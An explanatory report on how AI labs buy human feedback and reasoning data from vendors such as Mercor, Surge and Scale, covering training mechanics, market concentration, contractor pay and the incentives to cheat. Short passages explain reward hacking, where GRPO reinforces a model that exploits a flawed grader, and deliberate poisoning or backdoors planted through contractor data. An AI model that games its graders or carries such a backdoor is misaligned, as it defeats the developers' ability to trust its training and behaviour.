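# Supply chain integrity of outsourced human feedback and reasoning data

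## What labs buy from human data vendors and how it enters training

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gains most of its command of language in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After pretraining, it continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Developers therefore train it further in a phase called post-training, which requires data that people have written or judged for the purpose. The labs that build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others) buy much of this data from vendors, which recruit and manage the people who produce it. These people are contractors whom the vendor pays by the hour or by the task, and they are usually not employees of the vendor or the lab.

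Data in this supply chain has integrity if it reaches the training run as the lab ordered it, meaning that a suitably qualified person produced it according to the instructions and no one has altered it since. Many integrity problems arise because a lab can read every item it receives but mostly cannot watch the contractor at work.

### The products

The oldest product is the demonstration. A contractor receives a prompt, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue," and writes the answer a good assistant would give. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on demonstrations and made it the default model for developers in January 2022, as the company announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*.

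The other main type of data used to train InstructGPT was the preference comparison. A contractor reads two model answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, without writing anything. If the answers are emails declining a wedding invitation, for example, the contractor might choose the one that doesn't invent an excuse. Human feedback includes comparisons, scores on a scale and written corrections.

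A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. For a memo on whether a tenant can leave a lease early, a lawyer might award points for stating the notice period and citing the right statute, and deduct points for telling the tenant to stop paying rent. A worked solution is a problem with its answer and the steps between, such as a chemistry question about the yield of a reaction with each line of the calculation written out. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes contractors who deliver full solutions with explanations, and others who grade a model's attempts and comment on the errors.

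The most elaborate product is a task for reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. It has a prompt, a simulated workspace called an environment, and a grader that determines whether an attempt earns reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Software engineers build the environment, while accountants, doctors or lawyers devise the tasks and specify what deserves reward. In the trade, "reasoning data" means rubrics, worked solutions and RL tasks.

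### One item from order to training run

A rubric task is a useful example because a contractor has described the work firsthand. In The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, Dzieza tells the story of Katya, a pseudonymous writer who had lost content-marketing work to AI. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) also tells it at length in Chinese.

The item begins at the lab as instructions that specify which skill to target, what a good answer looks like, and what contractors may not do. The lab can see and change everything at this point. The vendor learns from the instructions what the lab is trying to improve, and Barber and Denain list keeping such priorities confidential among the reasons some labs now make more of their data in-house.

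Next the vendor finds people, sometimes through another firm. A recruiter called Crossing Hurdles advertised copywriting on LinkedIn at $45 an hour and up, which led an applicant named Katya to Mercor, a large vendor. Fortune (2026) describes entry to Mercor as an application followed by an interview with an AI, which in Katya's case was a male voice named Melvin. To start work, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. The vendor then knows her name, her history and something of how she works, but the lab may not know any of this.

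Katya, a contractor, joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. Only the contractor knows for certain whether she wrote from her own knowledge, reworked an old item, asked a chatbot, or lent somebody her login, because monitoring software gives the vendor only a partial view.

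She in turn knew little about the buyer. Managers called it "the client" and did not tell her the purpose of the project. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, drawing on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, says Kenyan labellers were similarly uninformed and worked on projects with names like Pillbox Bratwurst. This secrecy leaves honest contractors with only the guidelines to settle doubtful cases, though it also means that malicious contractors cannot be sure which model their work will reach.

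The item then goes to a reviewer, often another contractor, who can correct, reject or approve it. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained documents on OpenAI projects in which reviewers check colleagues' work for signs of AI use. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors. The reviewers do not see the text being written, so they judge from the finished version and a few outward clues, such as a suspiciously short completion time.

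After review, the vendor can still drop or edit items before delivering the batch. A lab that receives only the final text cannot tell the contractor's words from the reviewer's or the vendor's. To distinguish them, it would need each item's provenance, which is the record of who produced it, how, when and with what tools. How much of that record the lab receives depends on private contracts. Some labs run more of the process themselves. OpenAI has an internal platform for contractors named Feather, according to Kourabi and Patel. A lab that hosts the work can log timings and edits, but it still cannot see whether a contractor is using a chatbot on their phone.

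Lab staff filter each batch of data, mix it with others and train a model on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and staff cannot easily trace a later behaviour back to a particular item. Vendors may not know how their products are used either. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used his environments for RL and how much for generating examples to imitate. Kourabi and Patel report that labs also keep website replicas for future models and feed logs of earlier runs into other stages of training, so a faulty item can affect models after the one it was bought for.

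### How the data acts on the model

Labs use demonstrations to train a model by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab adjusts the model's weights to make each word of the contractor's answer more probable given the prompt. The model learns the answer's mistakes along with its facts and tone. The lab can train on a worked solution in the same way, including the steps, or use only the final answer to grade the model's own attempts.

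Comparisons need an intermediate stage, because a bare preference for A over B does not tell the training process how good some third answer would be. The lab first converts a large number of comparisons into a scoring function. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired contests and a close relative of the ratings used in chess. It gives each answer a number r, its reward, and relates the rewards to people's choices:

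P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every reward would not change it.

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output one such number instead of text. To fit it, the lab runs both answers in each comparison through it and uses the formula to compute P, the probability of the choice the contractor made. The lab then adjusts the weights to raise P across the comparisons, by minimising the sum of -log P. Each comparison pushes on the gap between its two rewards with a strength of 1 - P, so the choices to which the reward model gave the lowest probability move it most, even if they were mistakes.

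The language model then writes answers to new prompts, and the fitted reward model scores them in place of the contractors. RL makes the kinds of answers that score highly more likely. Labs commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared. A limited number of human choices therefore determines the scores of far more text than the contractors read.

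A grader assigns reward directly, without a reward model trained on human preferences. The language model attempts the task many times, a unit test or an answer key scores each attempt, and training reinforces what the model did in the successful attempts. Rubrics are a mixed case because a second language model typically reads the answer, marks it against the criteria, and returns the total as the reward.

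A bad grader can distort training more than a bad comparison, because it scores every attempt at its task, while the comparison is one among thousands. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, compares attempts at the same task with one another, so a task that every attempt passes, or every attempt fails, provides no training signal. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Suppose that 2 attempts in 64 pass. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each pass a weight of about +5.6 and each failure about -0.2. If both passes exploited a flaw in the grader, training reinforces the exploit with the same large weight. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. The interviewees named resistance to it as the most important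 mark of quality.

### From general ratings to rubrics and environments

For some years, labs typically bought general work in bulk. Privacy International, relying mostly on reporting from 2023 and 2024, treats non-specialist labellers as the norm and doctors or lawyers as a niche. It cites pay in Kenya as low as $2 an hour.

Ratings of this sort taught chatbots to sound clever without making them dependable, and by 2025, according to 凤凰网, people in the industry worried that progress would stall. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs and a model can practise against that check. No comparable check existed for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the labs set out to create one by paying professionals to write down what good work in their field consists of. Kourabi and Patel add that pretraining could draw on the whole internet, whereas people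 must build most RL tasks from scratch. As of January 2026, humans still wrote most rubrics, although a few companies were trying to have models write them.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a single RL task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate from Mechanize, an environment company, that a lab spends around $2,400 on computing for each task in training. On those figures, buying a poor task to save a few hundred dollars is a false economy. Established vendors that used to sell mainly human-labelled data now sell environments as well, and in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a specialist maker of them (Riley (2026), *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the need for specialised knowledge compounds as models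 improve, though he is not a neutral source, since he was announcing a $750 million funding round. Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, according to *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations with Tyler).

Labs still buy general feedback, and some of it is no longer cheap. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating and critiquing the replies, under the codename Project Lily. Two aims are to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter and agree, and to stop it presenting itself as human. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) adds that reviewers check whether the reply answers the prompt and look for condescension, stray emojis and stock AI phrasing.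 To avoid sounding human, ChatGPT may say that it found some information but may not begin a remark with "as a chef". The contractors earn more than $50 an hour.

Lily reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so a pleasant, modest reply with a subtle error could be rated highly. One reviewer complained that the rules kept changing and often conflicted. The project also gives contractors sensitive material from the lab. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that contractors see no usernames but can see a summary of ChatGPT's memory of the user, sometimes including hints of where the person lives. OpenAI filters out personal details first but concedes that some get through. Anthropic and Google also have people review conversations.

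Cox describes Lily's contractors as training ChatGPT, while Tech Times UK describes the project as evaluation. Ratings like these can be used for either. If a lab used the same pool of people for both training and evaluation, it would have trouble noticing a bias they all shared.

### Four ways the data goes wrong

Bad items that look alike on arrival can have quite different causes. The causes differ in what the person intended and whether the resulting errors are random or skewed in one direction.

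The second question matters because random and consistent errors affect averages differently. Suppose 60% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of the raters click at random, A's share falls to 58%, and A still wins. If that fifth always choose B, A's share falls to 48%, and a reward model fitted to the data will rank the worse answer first. Collecting more data of the same kind makes up for random clicking but doesn't correct a consistent bias toward B.

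An honest error is a mistake by someone who is trying to do the task, such as a chemist who drops a minus sign or a tired rater who misreads a prompt. These errors are mostly random, but they become systematic when they have a common cause, such as an ambiguous guideline or a misconception widespread in a profession. Clashing rules of the kind the Lily reviewer described are another plausible cause.

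People who commit fraud for pay want the money without supplying the promised work or qualifications, and have no interest in what the model learns. This kind of fraud includes spam (submissions with no real attempt at the task), invented credentials and traded accounts. Random clicking produces random errors, while always choosing the first answer biases the data toward that answer regardless of quality.

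Undeclared AI use means passing off a model's output as human work where the project forbids it. The motive is often the same as in fraud, or just fatigue, as with one dismissed contractor who told Cox of needing "a little boost". It deserves its own category because the item may be correct and still not be the human work the lab paid for. Its errors also tend to be less varied than those of careless workers, since many people consulting the same chatbot may well repeat the same mistake.

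Deliberate poisoning means adding or altering data to change how the trained model behaves. The errors are designed to push in the same direction. The attacker may want to damage the model generally or to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger the attacker chose is present. The same person may submit both spam and poisoned data. Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox of either choosing answers at random or purposely picking the worst, to sabotage the training. The random choices have the effect of spam, and the worst-answer choices are crude poisoning. The contractor doubted that either made much difference with hundreds of other people rating too.

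## Who supplies the data and how concentrated the market is

Three private American vendors, Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, supply much of the human data that frontier labs buy, and a larger number of smaller firms compete with them. The figures below come from leaked documents, company statements to investors and the press, and outside estimates, rather than from published, audited accounts.

### Mercor

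Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting marketplace that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. According to 凤凰网, it changed its business because so many AI developers asked it to find professionals who could write training data. The best evidence of its size comes from leaked financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. They show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About 91% of the half-year revenue, roughly $560 million, came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

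Gross revenue counts everything customers spend, including the money passed on to contractors, which is about two thirds of the total according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. So around $410 million of the $614 million went to contractors, and Mercor kept about $205 million for staff, computing and everything else. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays Bloomberg, gives a similar range of 60% to 70% and puts the payments at more than $4 million a day. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. To reach that, it would have to pay contractors a smaller share of revenue or sell more products that need fewer contractor hours.

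The larger numbers in the press are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Foody, the chief executive, announced that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). That is about $167 million for June, compared with an average of about $90 million a month over the previous five months. The research firm Sacra estimates annualised revenue of $3 billion by the end of October. The company is growing very fast, but its annualised revenue would fall just as fast if a large customer left.

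In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. Part of the money bought shares from employees, and Riley notes that the company has not disclosed how much was new capital. Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, but the company's own figure for people working in a typical week, reported by 凤凰网, is about 30,000, or 0.6% of the network. Mercor has about 400 full-time staff, which makes about 75 active contractors per employee.

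In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a maker of training environments, along with its team, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise on. Foody had earlier invested his own money in Deeptune, which Dina (2026) raises as a conflict of interest in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. The deal also means a single company can now supply labs with the simulated workplace, the tasks and the experts who judge the agents' attempts.

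Mercor also sells to Chinese developers, though how much is unclear. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk, drawing on an August report in Forbes, puts these sales at about 2% of second-quarter revenue. That is at most about $12 million, since Mercor's revenue for the whole half-year was $614 million. In December the company's head confirmed that it has Chinese clients but said they account for under 1% of revenue, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian summary of a later Forbes story. The two figures could both be correct if they cover different periods. The share may also grow. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, that Mercor intends to open an Asian office in 2027 and wants more clients in the region, including Chinese model developers.

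### Surge, Scale and the smaller vendors

Surge AI has grown without outside investors. Its founder, Edwin Chen, had worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook, where he disliked the mislabelled data that vendors supplied. In *Feeding the machine*, he called those vendors "body shops". *Feeding the machine* puts Surge's 2024 revenue above $1 billion, compared with a reported $870 million for Scale. The *Surge AI* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, copied from Wikipedia, gives Surge's revenue as $1.2 billion and lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as customers. Surge had only 110 employees in 2025. It recruits contractors through a subsidiary, Data Annotation Tech, so people can work for Surge for months without seeing its name.

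A former Scale employee said Surge often did better than Scale when customers audited both, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with 1B revenue* (2025). This is one person's account, and the audits are private.

Most of the other vendors grew out of related businesses. According to Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Handshake runs a job network for students and graduates, and Turing supplied software engineers before it sold training data. Handshake's AI business is unusual in employing experts full time, about 800 of them according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). Invisible and AfterQuery also sell to labs, and Appen, an older labelling company, serves Chinese developers. Barber and Denain also report a growing number of start-ups that make only RL environments.

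| Vendor | Revenue | People | Known customers | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million gross, first half of 2026 | About 400 staff; about 30,000 contractors active in a week | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab | Revenue from leaked documents; contractors and customers from company statements; staff from the press |
| Surge AI | $1 billion to $1.2 billion, 2024 | 110 staff, 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic | Press reports |
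| Scale AI | $870 million, 2024 | – | Meta; before mid-2025 also Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI | Press reports |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million a year from Chinese customers | – | Chinese labs | Press report |
| Handshake AI | – | About 800 full-time experts | – | Press report |

These figures give only bounds on market share, and 2024 is the only year with figures for both Surge and Scale. If Surge took in $1.2 billion and Scale $870 million, Surge had 58% of their combined revenue and a smaller share of the whole market, since other vendors also sold data. This upper bound assumes that both totals count the same kind of sales. If some of Scale's revenue came from customers other than AI developers, Surge's share of what the labs bought could have been higher.

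The gap in the data is wider for 2026. Mercor's $560 million from model developers is the minimum they spent in those six months, but Mercor's share of the total can't be calculated because Surge's and Scale's revenue for the period is unknown. If Surge kept up its 2024 pace and all of its sales went to labs, Mercor's share was at most 48%, and it was lower if Surge grew. Labs' spending on their own data teams is also unknown, and arguably belongs in the total.

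### Meta's purchase of almost half of Scale

Until 2025, Scale was the best-known vendor, and Google was its largest customer. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing it at about $29 billion, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, into Meta's AI lab. Scale then lost Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI "almost overnight", according to *Top 10 data annotators for AI labs 2026 benchmark*, a blog post that cites CNBC.

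Customers worried about leaks because a competitor now owned nearly half of the company that received their instructions. Buteau relays a Reuters report from 13 June 2025 that Google already planned to leave for this reason, so the decision took days at most. How long the work took to move is less certain, since a lab has reasons to let projects already under way finish.

Meta, too, has bought data from Scale's rivals, even though it owns 49% of Scale. It was buying from Mercor until it paused the work after a security breach there in March 2026, and it is listed as a Surge customer. Meta presumably found something in their data that Scale did not offer.

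A similar problem may arise in China. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人, 2026) reports that UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was in talks to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. Alibaba was rumoured to be leading the round, with Tencent also taking part, and both companies develop models. If the deal went through, their competitors would have to consider, as Google did with Scale, whether to buy data from a company partly owned by a rival.

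### Three kinds of concentration

"Concentration" can mean that labs depend on few vendors, that vendors depend on few labs, or that the same contractors work through several vendors. Each creates a different risk, and only the first two appear in company accounts.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all buy from both Mercor and Surge, so each has at least two large suppliers, but a serious failure at either would affect all three labs at once. How much that matters depends on how much the labs need these vendors, and observers disagree about this. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats expert data from Mercor, Surge and Turing as a large part of the reason models keep improving. Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, considers labelling companies important but "not absolutely crucial", and notes that customers have cut their spending from time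 to time. The two views are compatible if labs can manage without any given vendor for a while but not without expert data for long.

Suppliers' dependence on the labs is easier to measure. Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from model developers, so it is exposed to any change of plan at a few labs. In *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein draws the same risk from the leaked figures. However, the 91% is a total for all model developers and doesn't show whether one lab accounts for most of it or five share it equally. Contractors are the first to be affected when plans change. Katya, the writer introduced at the start of this account, had begun her first Mercor project only two days earlier when it stopped without warning. A supervisor soon announced that it was cancelled.

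A lab that provides a large part of a vendor's income can insist on audits, named reviewers, or a record of who wrote what. But the vendor also has a reason to keep quiet about a bad batch, because it might lose the account. Mercor expects to depend less on foundation model developers. It forecasts that start-ups and large companies will together provide more of its revenue than these developers by 2028, and that the developers' share will fall below a third by 2030. Mercor made these forecasts while raising money, so they are better read as a plan than as a prediction.

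Shared contractors are the hardest to see from outside and may matter most for the integrity of the data. Suppose four vendors recruit from the same pool of tax specialists, and 30% of the pool misunderstand the same rule about home offices. About 30% of the relevant rubrics from each vendor will then contain the mistake. If one lab buys from two of these vendors and a second lab buys from the other two, both labs train on the same error even though they have no supplier in common. Comparing vendors would not expose the error, because their error rates match, and a lab could easily take the match as a sign of quality.

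A little algebra shows how far extra vendors help. Suppose each vendor's data has an average error that varies by the same amount from vendor to vendor, and let c be the part of that variance that comes from causes common to all of them. For a lab that buys equally from k vendors, the variance of the overall error is a fraction of the single-vendor figure:

c + (1 - c)/k

If none of the variance comes from causes the vendors share, c is zero and using four vendors cuts the variance to 25% of its single-vendor level. If half of the variance comes from shared causes, four vendors cut it only to 62.5%, and no number of vendors can bring it below 50%.

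Nobody has published a value for c, or a count of people who work for more than one vendor. Some overlap exists, since one of the contractors who spoke to Cox had worked on models for several companies, and vendors' recruiting practices would not stop someone from signing up with both Data Annotation and Mercor. Subcontracting could add to the overlap, because two vendors with separate contracts could well end up using the same workers. Z Finance describes Chinese orders worth 5 million yuan that pass through successive layers of subcontractors until the price per item is between 1.5 and 3 yuan.

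Labs that buy the same product can also receive the same errors. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes found vendors offering standardised datasets to more than one buyer, and ChinaTalk reported that some vendors adapt or reuse RL environments. Roko's Basilisk adds that some of the packages draw on methods that vendors first developed in custom projects for American labs. If a model can fool the grader in a reused environment, every lab that trains on that environment may reward the same trick.

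Most of the public argument about this reuse concerns China. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American vendors, according to two entrepreneurs who told Forbes they got the estimate from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, wants Washington to use existing law to stop the sales. The founders of Micro1 and Scale have also criticised Mercor for making such sales, though both companies compete with it. These reports are evidence that vendors sell similar material to several labs.

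### The case for several vendors and an in-house team

A lab could reasonably argue that it already manages these risks. When Scale's customers left in the summer of 2025, their models' progress did not visibly pause, which suggests that no vendor is irreplaceable. Buying from several vendors also lets a lab compare them. The most direct way is an ablation, in which the lab trains one copy of a model with a vendor's data and another without it, then measures the difference. According to Z Finance, large Chinese developers now run these tests on each vendor's data and permanently drop vendors whose data does not help. A vendor with only a handful of customers has a strong incentive to avoid being dropped.

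In-house work gives a lab more control, because the lab chooses the workers and can watch them. bayesiansapien (2026), a blogger summarising the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writes that Chinese labs found the data industry's quality rather poor and often preferred to build data and environments themselves, with researchers spending a good deal of their own time on it. American labs also do some of this work, but Kourabi and Patel explain that they still outsource a lot of it partly because tasks such as copying existing websites for a model to practise on are slow, routine software engineering.

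This protects well against one vendor's failures, such as a careless review team, a leak or a sudden closure, but less well against errors that vendors share. An ablation shows whether data raises the scores the lab measures, so faulty data will look helpful if the test writers and the data writers hold the same misconception. An in-house team protects against this only if the lab recruits and checks it separately. A lab that staffs its team with the vendors' best contractors gains better supervision but keeps many of the same misconceptions. Changing vendors also offers limited protection, since the customers who left Scale together had only a few other large suppliers to choose from.

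### What labs disclose

Labs reveal very little about who supplies their data. The fullest public statement from a large lab is in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public. Asked for its five largest sources of new human-made data, Anthropic answered that it uses internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and that further details are proprietary. It scored zero on that question and on disclosure of the instructions it gives those sources and of the workers' pay, location and protection, although the assessors credited it with publishing significant detail on wellbeing standards for crowd workers. Most of what outsiders know about who buys from whom therefore comes from vendors seeking investment and from leaks.

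Anthropic said it stays silent to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. There is also a security argument for silence, because anyone who wanted to tamper with a model could use a published list of vendors to decide where to apply for work. That argument is somewhat weaker now that Mercor names its largest customers to investors. A lab could also publish some information without naming its vendors, for example how many it uses, what share of its data comes from the largest, and whether it checks for contractors who work through more than one.

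Two laws require some disclosure about training data, but neither requires developers to report how much came from each vendor or whether the same people produced data for several vendors. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. A lab can arguably comply with a phrase such as "data from paid contractors". The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train general-purpose models, on a European Commission template that focuses mainly on copyright holders and scraped websites.

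## How pay and supervision shape the quality of the work

Vendors advertise their pay rates, but labs do not publish what their contractors earn. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 rates that 49 platforms were advertising in early December. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have offered up to $400 an hour to a civil rights attorney and $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics.

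Advertised pay for expert work varies widely between vendors. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* puts the median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents at $300 an hour at Surge and $24 at Volga Partners, a smaller vendor. The category is broad, so part of that gap probably reflects different work. Pay can also differ within one team. The Nation (2025) found that workers supplied by staffing agencies to GlobalLogic, a vendor to Google, earned about two thirds of their colleagues' wages because the agencies took a cut.

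*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, is the fullest account of lower-paid data work. The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers at 28 vendors between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. The survey went out through social media and worker networks after a pilot among union members, so people with grievances were probably more likely to respond. Its percentages are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is among contractors.

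### Hourly pay with a time limit

Some vendors pay by the task and others by the hour, but hourly pay often comes with a limit on how long a task may take. A strict limit makes hourly pay close to a fixed fee per task.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes pay and supervision at Outlier, the platform through which Scale hires contractors. Its reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 in depth. An on-screen timer tracks the work. When the allotted time runs out, the contractor can abandon the task or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, anyone who also overruns the extra time gets nothing. One teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two faults, but could find and fix only one and faced losing the whole fee.

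A former Outlier contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having two hours to make a model misbehave and not being paid if it didn't. That arrangement gives contractors a reason to report a doubtful failure as a real one. A rater at Telus, another Google vendor, described being paid for five minutes to check videos that could last three hours.

In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of them thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work, and over 60% at least occasionally skipped or escalated tasks for that reason. Skipping a task is more honest than rushing it, but it can leave the hardest tasks to workers who are willing to rush.

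### Projects that stop and start

Dzieza, who spoke to more than 30 workers and to people in management, traces the interruptions to how labs buy data. For example, a lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders a batch of data. The vendor recruits chemists, then pauses the project while the lab tests how the data affects the model. The lab may then ask for something slightly different, and the new instructions make each task slower. The work now costs more than the vendor estimated, so the vendor cuts pay or presses people to work faster.

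Pay therefore tends to fall just as the work gets harder. On her third project for Mercor, Katya had to write rubrics as before and also find a prompt that the model would fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed described rising demands and falling pay. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people to tag Instagram videos at $21 an hour, and invited them to do the same job at $16. It had also removed the help channels and the team leads, so contractors who were unsure of the instructions had nobody to ask.

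Longreads (2026) excerpts an account by Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whom four platforms hired and fired on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change." Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. Vendors may get little notice themselves. A senior employee of a large data company said that labs don't keep vendors informed, so vendors don't keep contractors informed either.

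### Monitoring, scoring and training

Vendors say they need monitoring software to count hours accurately and to stop contractors from using AI. Mercor's contractors run a program called Insightful, which tracks their computer activity and, when they stop typing, prompts them to say whether they are working. Mercor can deduct time that the program classifies as unproductive.

Chris, a television producer, saw colleagues admit in Slack that they had overrun a task and then disappear from the project the next day. He began switching off the time tracker, Insightful, while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he went over the target. A retail expert on another project also switched it off, after her target had fallen from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. She asked chatbots to devise the prompt and another chatbot to make it sound human. In both cases the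 vendor sees a finished task and a short recorded time. The short times may persuade a manager that the target is reasonable.

Contractors often do not know what their vendor counts as good work. Only 14% of the union's respondents said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, and 36% said they were very unclear. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. One former Outlier worker lost three months of work until a manager intervened, and concluded that an automated flag was the only cause. A contractor who cannot tell what reviewers want has good reason to focus on what the vendor visibly measures, usually speed.

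Unpaid training similarly weakens effort, because every hour spent on the guidelines lowers the effective hourly wage. John, a British contractor for Outlier, told AlgorithmWatch that over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. At his starting rate of $15 an hour, he earned $11.25 an hour with training included. Among independent contractors in the union survey, 56% said they received no pay for training. Nearly half of all respondents said they got tasks without adequate training several times a week or more.

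When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about accusations of wage theft, the company replied but would not answer the specific questions. Its general manager, Xiaote Zhu, describes the work as a flexible, low-commitment way to earn extra income, and says contributors have earned hundreds of millions of dollars from it in a year.

### When cheating pays

A simple model connects these conditions to the temptation to cheat. Suppose a contractor can do a task properly or have a chatbot do it against the rules. Let w be the value of an hour of her time, h the hours that cheating saves, p the chance that the vendor catches her, P the pay she would forfeit, and F the future earnings she would lose. Cheating pays when

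w × h > p × (P + F)

A task might pay a fixed fee of $150 and take three hours of honest work, or half an hour with a chatbot. Cheating then saves the worker 2.5 hours (h), which gains her $75 if her next-best use of an hour is worth $30. These figures are all assumptions, though the fee for three hours' work matches the median advertised rate of $50 an hour.

Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 2.4% (75/3,150) if she stands to lose $3,000 in future earnings, or 30% (75/250) if she stands to lose only $100. Future earnings here are the $20 an hour she makes above her next-best option, so $3,000 corresponds to another 150 hours of work and $100 to another five. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined.

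Checks also miss some cheating, so the vendor has to examine a larger share of the work than these percentages suggest.

| Future earnings at stake | Chance of detection needed | Share of tasks to check if checks catch half of cheating | Share to check if they catch a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| $500 | 11.5% | 23% | 46% |
| $100 | 30% | 60% | Checking everything is not enough |

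In this example, insecure work therefore needs more than twelve times as much detection as steady work, and if the checks are weak, no amount of checking will deter cheating. A vendor could instead raise F by promising more work to people whose tasks pass the checks.

Other features of the industry also keep F low. Many contractors sign up with several vendors, so dismissal by one does not end their income. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from building a reputation they could take elsewhere, so they have less reputation to lose.

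Financial need has the opposite effect. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes European research in which about 8% of data workers depended on the work as their main income. In the American union survey, 45% had no other job. These workers have a lot to lose if the work would otherwise continue, but little if the project is about to end anyway.

The model leaves out honesty and pride. Chris could have used a chatbot but chose to work for free, and many of the union's interviewees took pride in their work. Checks are needed for people who would cheat if it paid, and nobody knows what share of contractors would.

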